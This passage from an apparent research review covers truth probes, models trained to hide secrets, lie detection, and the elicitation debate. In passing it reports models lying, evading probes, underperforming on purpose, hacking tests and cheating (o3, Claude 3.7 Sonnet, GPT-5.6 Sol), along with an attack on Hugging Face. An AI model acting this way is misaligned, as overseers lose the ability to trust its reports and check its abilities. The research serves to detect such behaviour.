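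CCS did no better on statements of this kind, with 50–57% accuracy. In the model's last layer, the probe gave ordinary sentences an average probability of 97% and negated ones 4%, so it had mostly learned to detect negation, which subtracting the averages was supposed to prevent.

More varied training data might fix the problem with negation, but Levinstein and Herrmann also raised a conceptual objection. A probe could learn "true and commonly believed" instead of "true". For any claim x and any property P, the rules of probability require that

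Pr(x is true and has P) + Pr(x is false or lacks P) = 1.

The wrong concept therefore passes the same consistency check as the right one. Labels don't solve the problem either, because people can label a statement confidently only if they know whether it is true, and most such statements are also commonly believed.

A probe can be accurate without revealing what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann give the example of someone whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The person can forecast prices accurately by reversing the uncle's advice, but those forecasts aren't the uncle's beliefs, because he relies on his own when he buys shares. Levinstein and Herrmann adopt three conditions that Harding proposed for deciding whether a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use that information in its task, and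 it must be possible for the pattern to be wrong.

A later paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), proposed four standards for a belief-like state. Roughly, the state should be accurate, cohere with the model's other such states, and represent truth in the same way across subjects, and the model should use it in deciding what to output. A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree. The last is the easiest to test by experiment, because researchers can change the state and see whether the output changes. A probe's accuracy alone can't show that a state meets this standard.

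Some critics deny that language models could have beliefs, since their training teaches them only to predict the next token. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that a system may track the truth as a means to some other goal. Evolution selected people for reproduction, for example, yet people form accurate beliefs about many things. The argument shows only that models could have beliefs, and Herrmann and Levinstein leave the question of whether they do to experiments.

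### Later probes and common misconceptions

Later work has partly overcome the problem with negation. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements at different layers of a model. Probes in early layers were nearly perfect on similar statements but ranked negated ones almost exactly backwards. Probes trained the same way in the middle layers worked well on negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann tested only late layers of their model, so this difference between early and middle layers doesn't explain their result, but it shows that failure at one layer is weak evidence about the others.

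*Social Priors* (2026) fitted a single direction in the activations of Qwen3-32B, using a method that separates truth from the effects of negation, and then applied it without further fitting to 15 models, including fine-tuned versions. On 200 new statements, the chance that a random true statement scored above a random false one (AUROC) ranged from 94% to 100%. But with a threshold strict enough that only 1% of false statements passed, typically only half of the true ones did.

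The fine-tuned models had learned different, incompatible descriptions of the world. In all 12 cases the researchers could test, negating the descriptions' claims lowered the probe's score for the description a model had learned and raised its scores for the others. The descriptions can't all be right, so the probe seems to follow what each model has learned and not only what the probe's human labellers thought. A probe would need to do this on a model that knows more than the labellers do.

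Whether a probe works also depends on the kind of falsehood. According to *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on any of five types of truth in Llama-3.3-70B worked well on the other four, but probes trained on sycophantic lies did not work on those five types. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together worked on all of them. The gap between sycophancy and the other types was larger in post-trained models than in base models. Training a model for approval may therefore also make its flattering falsehoods harder for an ordinary truth probe to detect.

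These experiments mostly use statements that researchers can label easily, where truth and common opinion seldom differ. TruthfulQA is a better test because its questions target common misconceptions. On Chinchilla, Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and two simpler methods had poor accuracy with a plain prompt. The methods were more accurate when the prompt included instructions to read each question literally and avoid common myths. The prompt's effect was less systematic for other models.

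Farquhar and colleagues took this as evidence against the methods, since a detector of knowledge shouldn't depend on such details. But the instruction may matter because CCS can find truth only if the model is evaluating whether the statement is true, and a warning about myths might make it do so. Either way, someone using the plain prompt would have had trouble separating what is true from what people say. Researchers could detect the problem because TruthfulQA comes with reference answers. If experts shared a misconception, the reference answers would contain it too, and a probe that reproduced it would score well.

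Probing is also difficult because many statements are neither clearly true nor clearly false to a model. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) identifies three flawed assumptions in existing probes and proposes a probe that can sort statements into more than two classes.

### Secrets that models were trained to keep

Researchers can be more certain of what a model knows if they put the knowledge there. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while denying that they had it:

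- One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever saying it.
- One gives advice that suits a user of a particular gender but denies knowing the user's gender.
- One follows an encoded instruction in the prompt but refuses to reveal what it is.

The training data never includes the secret word or states the user's gender, so those models had to infer their secrets. To check that they had succeeded, the researchers gave them tasks that require knowing the secret. For example, a model that has learned the secret word should keep choosing it when asked to give hints about any word it likes. The trained models did about as well on these tasks as models that had the secret in their prompts.

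A smaller language model then acted as an auditor and tried to guess each secret using different techniques. The most effective were starting the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:" and having it write the user's next message, neither of which uses activations. Both often made the model reveal its secret. Training had probably taught secrecy mainly as part of the assistant's role, which would explain why the model revealed secrets when writing as the user.

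Techniques that read the activations also consistently helped the auditor, but less. One was the logit lens, which converts activations from a middle layer into the words the model would predict from them. Another used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into features people can interpret. Both techniques could pick up signals associated with "female" while the gender model denied knowing the user's gender.

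Cywiński and colleagues told the auditor what kind of secret to look for, an advantage it wouldn't have with an ordinary model. The secrets were also simple and easy to put into words. If a model knew something that people did not, an auditor might not know what to ask about, and nobody could confirm its guess.

### Lie detection and training for honesty

Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, compared a wider range of methods on Anthropic's Claude models. They define a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false, whether or not it intends to deceive. In each of their five settings, they needed evidence that the model knew better:

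| Setting | What the model lies about | Evidence that it knows |
|---|---|---|
| Harm pressure | Answers that the user seems likely to misuse | It answers correctly when the question is neutral |
| Password lock | Mathematics problems | It solves them at least 75% of the time with the password |
| Secret instruction | An encrypted instruction in the prompt | It follows the instruction |
| Hidden goal | A goal it learned in training | It pursues the goal, and some prompts bring out admissions |
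| Role pressure | Facts that its assigned role gives it a reason to deny | It states them when the pressure is gone |

The researchers did not let any method use labels from these settings, because developers would have no such labels for questions they couldn't check. The best method was to fine-tune the models on unrelated examples of honesty, such as admitting to deceptive instructions or to an earlier lie. This raised the average rate of honest responses from 27% to 52%, and adding prompts that encouraged honesty raised it to 65%. The examples contained none of the answers the models had been hiding, so the training must have brought out knowledge they already had.

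Quoting a response back to the model and asking whether it contained falsehoods detected lies with an AUROC of 0.82, which honesty training and a better prompt raised to 0.88. Truth probes did so badly in two settings that the researchers stopped testing them, though they caution that more development might have helped. The researchers also found a feature in the activations of Claude Haiku 3.5 that tracked the correct multiple-choice answer and detected every lie under harm pressure. The information was therefore present in the activations, but a general truth probe is not guaranteed to find it.

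On ordinary requests, most of the detectors flagged about 5% of responses, and some of those flagged did contain mistakes. Even a low rate of false alarms can be a problem when lies are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 responses are lies, and a detector catches 80 of them but also flags 5% of the honest responses. Only 14% of the 575 responses it flags are lies.

These lies were also relatively easy to detect because a model could deny a fact in one conversation and identify the denial as false in another. Wang and colleagues had not tried hard to build models that lied consistently. If a model did lie consistently, asking it about its own statements would be much less useful.

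Some of the evidence of knowledge was also weak. When the password-locked model simulated the user's reply, it described 77% of incorrect solutions as wrong, but also 40% of correct ones. The hidden goal was the hardest case, partly because the researchers weren't sure how well the model knew its own goal.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four detectors on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs, which Cooney verified by reading the models' written reasoning. On prompted lies, all four detectors did better with more capable models. On the trained liars, the detectors that used activations or output probabilities did much worse. Only a judge that read the model's reasoning remained strong, with 82% accuracy when true and false responses count equally. Part of its success came from the choice of models, because the test would have excluded any model that kept its belief out of its reasoning,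 where Cooney could not verify it.

Models can also learn to defeat probes. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes both a method for reading knowledge that a model won't reveal and a model trained to evade that method. The paper recommends combining the method with other checks. If a developer rewarded a model for passing a truth probe, the probe would become another proxy objective, and the model might learn to satisfy it without becoming more honest.

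Deception doesn't always involve a false statement. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) tested three open models and found that some could reliably deceive by saying misleading things that weren't false. A probe that looks only for false statements will miss such cases, which include the paltering that Liang and colleagues observed in shopping assistants.

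Most of these tests also depend on someone knowing the right answer. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) tests probes on Liars' Bench, a dataset in which a reply counts as a lie if a model told to deceive answers incorrectly about a statement it otherwise gets right. If nobody knew the right answer, researchers could see that the model had changed its reply, but they couldn't tell which reply it believed.

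### What a model can put into words

A model may also have knowledge that it can't report, even if it isn't hiding anything. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic researchers published in July 2026, argues that a model can report and reason with only some of its internal contents. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that only a small part of the brain's activity is available in this way, while most processing is automatic.

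The researchers identify these contents using a tool called the Jacobian lens. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that the lens measures the average effect of an activation on the model's later outputs across many contexts. This picks out the concepts that the model is ready to put into words, which the researchers call the J-space. According to Anthropic, once "France" appears there, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent.

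The evidence comes from intervening in the model, so it doesn't depend on labels for what is true. When the researchers prevented Claude from using the J-space, it still conversed normally but lost what Anthropic calls its higher-order cognitive functions. This is good evidence that the model uses the contents of the J-space, which is one of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards for a belief. But being ready to say something is different from representing it as true. A model about to repeat the coughing myth is ready to say it whether or not it represents the myth as true.

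Anthropic also reports that the J-space is not involved in recalling simple facts. A fact such as who makes the Volvo B58 might therefore affect an answer without appearing there, so an auditor who didn't find it there couldn't conclude that the model lacked it. Knowledge that people don't have could be even harder to read, because the lens finds concepts through their effect on the words a model outputs. A concept that people have no word for might appear only as a few loosely related words, or not at all.

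## Whether alignment is easier when the model already has the knowledge

If a model's activations already distinguish true medical claims from false ones, its developers don't need to teach it medicine again. They only have to get it to give good advice based on what it has learned, which may take much less training. *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* includes this in its definition of a solution, which requires, among other things, that people can elicit a significant share of the benefits that superintelligent systems could bring.

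### Pointing to a concept the model has learned

Suppose a model has learned a million concepts, and its developers want it to follow one of them, "advice that helps the patient". Each yes-or-no label can at best rule out half of the remaining candidates. Since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million, 20 well-chosen labels could be enough to identify the right concept. A model without that concept might have to learn the answers to 10,000 medical questions one at a time, so 20 labels would teach it only 20 answers.

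Real training is far less efficient than this, but some results resemble it. Greenblatt and colleagues hid models' programming skill behind a password, and a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of that skill.

However, a model trained on human writing has probably also learned the concept "advice that a rater would approve of", which may be just as easy to pick out. The same difficulty arises with the direct translator and the human simulator. Existing knowledge therefore reduces how much developers have to teach the model, but they still need a way to separate the intended concept from similar ones.

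### Cotra's case for practising on existing models

Cotra proposed in 2021 that researchers look for models that seemed to perform poorly because of misalignment rather than a lack of ability, and then try to bring out their best performance. She used GPT-3's health advice as an example. She called these models "narrowly superhuman", meaning that they had the potential to outperform some group of people, such as crowd workers, at a particular task.

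Cotra excluded DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero as a candidate, although it plays Go better than any person and probably makes moves that top players couldn't recognise as good. Her reason was that a computer can determine exactly who has won a game of Go, and enough training on wins and losses will bring out the program's full ability. She allowed that such a system might still develop unwanted internal goals at some scale. She wanted "fuzzy" tasks, such as giving advice or writing stories, for which nobody can write down an adequate score. A reader suggested that AlphaGo Zero also differs because it has learned only about Go and so has no hidden knowledge to bring out.

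Cotra thought researchers should start from an existing model with well over a billion parameters, rely on human judgement, and aim for a useful result. Making the model larger didn't count, because that would add ability instead of bringing out ability it already had.

She expected the work to produce practical knowledge about choosing and training raters, wording their questions and combining their answers. She also expected it to provide better assistants for forecasting, policy and research before more powerful systems arrived. Without them, people whose goals are easy to measure, such as clicks or money, might gain an advantage over people whose goals are harder to measure.

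The work might also uncover a lasting solution to alignment, or test one that theorists had proposed. Cotra thought a method that works in every conceivable case might be impossible, but that one might exist for the ways models actually learn. She guessed that this possibility accounted for a third to three-quarters of the proposal's value.

She said the proposal did little about models that behave well only because they recognise they are in training. She hoped milder forms of this deception would appear first, in models too weak to do catastrophic harm.

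### Replies to the proposal

Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger, both then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), commented on a draft. Yudkowsky was more positive than Cotra had expected. He was mainly interested in the fact that nobody could say where GPT-3 kept its medical knowledge or make it apply that knowledge instead of some other pattern. He had more hope for research that looked for the knowledge inside the model than for training that treated the model as a black box.

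Cotra thought there was room for both. She doubted that neuroscience-like tools would still work once a model used concepts that people didn't have. Since then, text-based methods have done at least as well in some tests. In experiments by Cywiński and colleagues, the most effective ways to extract secrets did not use activations, although the secrets were simple enough for an auditor to recognise.

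Yudkowsky also warned against assuming that a successful method would keep working. Its success might depend on the model being unable to understand human psychology in detail, on fairly weak optimisation, or on using the model in situations like those in its training.

Hubinger wanted to aim directly at getting models to tell people everything they know, which Christiano had studied as "ascription universality". He argued that making GPT-3 a useful medical adviser would require a lot of engineering specific to medicine, and that researchers would learn more by working on truthful answers in general. Cotra replied that a call for honesty would attract work on errors that people could already spot, and would leave out projects she valued, such as having people who can't program train a coding model. Hubinger found her first point persuasive, but still expected much of the effort to go into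 product engineering.

Hubinger's goal is closer to the real problem, but progress towards it is harder to measure. Experts can judge how far a translation falls short, whereas nobody has a complete list of what an ordinary model knows, so nobody could confirm that its output included all of it.

Another reader questioned whether GPT-3 had any accurate medical knowledge to elicit. GPT-3 might have an accurate picture of medicine and also know the mistakes people make about it, in which case developers could train it to leave out the mistakes. Or it might have learned many things that people write about illness without being able to tell good advice from nonsense. Elicitation would then fail, because developers would need an outside source of truth to separate the two. The reader thought GPT-3 was somewhere between these extremes.

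GPT-3 may have been closer to the pessimistic extreme than Cotra hoped, since better prompts brought out few if any additional correct and informative answers on TruthfulQA. Later models look better in this respect, at least on familiar subjects. In experiments by Shrivastava and colleagues, even examples with random labels brought out much of what the models knew.

### Understanding a wish and acting on it

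An older objection starts from the premise that advanced AI systems will understand people well. Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which makes a specified future more likely. A user whose mother is in a burning building wishes for her to be farther from its centre. The wish doesn't specify that she be alive and unhurt, so throwing her out of the building would satisfy it.

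The device also has a button for users to press if they regret a wish, and it strongly avoids futures in which anyone presses it. It may therefore favour a future in which a burning beam kills the user before they can press the button.

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett separated two difficulties in granting wishes safely: specifying what people value, about as well as an ordinary person could judge it, and building a system that pursues those values. Barnett thought GPT-4 was well on the way to solving the first, because anyone could ask it whether an outcome was good and usually get a reasonable answer.

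He argued that researchers at MIRI had presented both problems as hard, and that progress on one should make them somewhat more optimistic, though he did not claim that GPT-4 cared about good outcomes. As evidence, he cited a 2017 talk in which Nate Soares discussed the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*, which is ordered to fill a cauldron and keeps going until it floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as a fictional picture of AI.

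Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He thought the hard part was reliably getting anything at all into a system's preferences, and that the complexity of human values made this harder and more dangerous.

The participants then argued about whether GPT-4 had made the target easier to specify. One summarised Barnett's position as being that a short program could now ask GPT what was good. A critic replied that a program to phone a stranger and ask the same question would be just as short, but wouldn't solve the problem. Others pointed out that, unlike the stranger, a language model could be built into the system and have access to all the system's information about a decision.

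That is an advantage, but it doesn't remove the problem of optimising a proxy. A system that searches hard for plans that GPT-4 rates highly will tend to find plans that GPT-4 overrates. The same would happen with a human judge.

The two sides also seem to have meant different things by "human values". GPT-4 can report what people would say if asked. Some of Barnett's critics appear to have meant what people would want after ideal reflection, and it is much less clear that GPT-4 can report that.

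Vojta Kovarik, another participant, thought that current models did care about people's preferences in some sense. For him the question was whether more powerful systems would do so robustly. They would have to avoid also pursuing other goals, apply the preferences correctly in new situations, and keep doing so under much stronger optimisation. He said he would become more optimistic if developers could make models that resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around their training) without separate input or output filters. This standard is useful because researchers can test models against it.

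### What a model's behaviour can show

A fictional dialogue from 2023 presents the dispute as an argument between Simplicia, an optimist, and Doomimir, a pessimist. Simplicia shows Doomimir a conversation in which GPT-4, acting as an assistant, agrees to let its user shut it down and change its goals. Doomimir calls this role-play, because a different prompt could just as easily make the model claim to be a cat. He compares the model to an alien whose captors force her to act in a play. She could learn an obedient character's lines perfectly while planning to rebel after the show.

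Simplicia answers that the alien had her own goals before she learned the lines, whereas a network's behaviour comes from its training. She gives the example of a small network that learned addition modulo 59, in which the count returns to zero on reaching 59. It trained on 80% of the 3,481 (59²) possible problems and then correctly solved the rest, about 696. There are roughly 10^1,232 ways to answer those remaining problems, nearly all of them wrong, but the network learned the intended rule.

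This shows that training can find the intended rule even when a vast number of other rules also fit the data. But it is a favourable case, because every label was correct and there was probably no equally simple rule that gave different answers on the test. When people label a model's answers, "say what the rater would say" may be such a rule.

Doomimir replies that evolution selected people for reproduction but produced people who use contraception. Simplicia thinks developers are in a better position because they choose both the training method and the data. The dialogue does not resolve the disagreement.

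A reader objected that GPT-4 had only responded to text about a shutdown, and that nobody had tried to shut it down. The reader suggested giving an AI agent a task, pausing it, inserting a message that its user is trying to turn it off, and watching what it plans and does next. Another reader proposed measuring how well models' stated intentions predict their actions.

Cases where a model acted against its user's wishes are better evidence than conversations. o3's timing exploit, which o3 disavowed when asked, and the attack on Hugging Face both support Doomimir's claim that understanding isn't enough.

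These results are weaker support for his alien with a plan of her own. GPT-5 cheated far less when Zhong and colleagues let it report that a task needed a person's attention. A habit rewarded in training would explain this more easily than a fixed hidden goal would.

### Views from 2025 and 2026

*Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* (2025) argues that getting models to do what their users intend is "basically happening", although its author is not fully convinced of the thesis. It describes current systems as nice and somewhat naive. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, also calls most current models "pretty well aligned" but considers the problem unsolved. A reply to that document argues that today's systems behave more like people than like ruthless optimisers, and that this counts against the predictions pessimists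 made before 2020.

In January 2026, six months before the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic alignment researcher Jan Leike wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that alignment increasingly looked solvable. He also listed warning signs in early models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning, including test hacking by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and frequent lying by o3.

*Alignment Is Proven To Be Tractable* (2026) divides alignment into choosing values, getting them into a model, preventing anything from overriding them, and applying them consistently across many situations and over long periods. It argues that the most progress has been made in getting values into a model. A language model learns roughly what "happiness" means from the way people use the word, so developers can describe the behaviour they want in English and train the model on examples of it. Anthropic has done this with Claude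 by having a model generate training examples from a written list of principles.

The same essay warns that jailbreaks still get around these values. It also warns that current models face an easy version of the problem, because they have little long-term memory and their values only have to last for one conversation.

Some critics think this kind of progress misses the point. In a discussion of *Alignment is not that hard*, one wrote that a model could show perfect understanding of human values while its internal processes pursued something else. This is possible, but existing results are some evidence against it. If training changes how a model acts in many unfamiliar situations, it has changed more than the model's ability to describe good behaviour. There is much less evidence about situations where the model could gain a lot by acting differently.

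### What a failed test can rule out

If models have abilities they don't show, a test gives only a lower bound on what they can do, and may miss much of it. This matters most when a company wants to establish that a model can't help with something dangerous, such as breaking into computer networks, because a low score may mean only that the testers failed to bring the ability out.

Chance is one reason testers can miss something a model is able to do. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, there is a 37% chance that 100 attempts will all fail. After 100 failures, testers can say with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below about 3%, the value of p for which (1 − p)^100 = 0.05. At a success rate of 1%, an attacker who makes 500 attempts has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

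More attempts with the same prompt don't show what another method could achieve. Suppose the model succeeds 2% of the time with a plain prompt, 10% with a carefully written one and 60% after fine-tuning on a few hundred demonstrations. What testers have learned is

success rate with the best method ≥ highest success rate found so far,

which is 60% here. They can't try every method, so they never obtain an upper limit in this way.

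They can still support a more limited claim, that attackers with a certain amount of money, skill and access are unlikely to succeed. The testers would have to try at least as hard as those attackers. If the developer has published the model's parameters, their attempts should include fine-tuning. It then makes little practical difference whether fine-tuning brings out an old ability or teaches a new one, because the attacker ends up with the same dangerous model.

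Testers can also check their methods on models in which researchers have deliberately hidden an ability, such as the password-locked ones. If their usual methods can't recover an ability they know is there, a score of zero on the real test is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability being tested. The 3% figure is also invalid for a model that deliberately underperforms, because its failures aren't independent.

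Scores can also overstate a model's ability, such as when it has seen the answers or cheats, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests. Only genuine successes therefore set a minimum for that ability.

Good behaviour is harder to establish by testing than ability is. One genuine success shows that a model has an ability, but a model that answers honestly in every test may still lie when it has more to gain from lying.

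### The part of the work that customers pay for

Companies have a commercial reason to bring out hidden ability because it makes models more useful. Cotra expected people to object that her proposal was close to ordinary product development. She replied that a company would often make a model larger instead, choose tasks that its raters could easily judge, and use shortcuts that worked for only one product. Her research would do the reverse, including deliberately using raters who knew less than the best available ones.

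She also thought the work was neglected. In 2021 she guessed that projects based on human demonstrations and feedback received at most hundreds of millions of dollars a year, compared with tens of billions for AI as a whole. She acknowledged that impressive results might attract investment and speed up AI development. But an extra dollar spent on this research would have to attract about $100 of other investment to speed up AI by the same proportion as it sped up the research, and she thought that was unlikely.

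Hubinger expected the practical knowledge and better assistants to emerge anyway. Events have largely supported him, since post-training has become a major source of improvement in commercial models. Cotra had agreed that this would probably happen, but thought the benefit would come from making it happen sooner.

Customers can reward only the improvements they notice. Suppose they can check 700 of every 1,000 answers. One project would correct 30 errors among those 700, and another would correct 60 errors among the other 300. Customers would notice only the first project's corrections. A third project might make the errors in the unchecked answers more convincing, and customers would like the result better even though it corrected nothing.

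Training for approval had much the same effect on the small models Wen and colleagues studied. Commercial pressure could therefore widen the gap between what models know and what they say on the questions where people most need help.

Companies also do some of the less visible work. For example, OpenAI researchers ran the weak-to-strong experiments. Some customers also discover hidden errors later, when a program fails or a treatment doesn't work, and can take their business elsewhere. But that feedback may arrive too late to prevent serious harm, and errors that nobody discovers produce no such feedback.

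*Alignment Is Proven To Be Tractable* also doubts that commercial pressures push companies to choose good values. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Greenblatt thinks people could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%, given political will for international coordination and significant investment in safety work. Customer demand for more helpful chatbots is unlikely to produce either.
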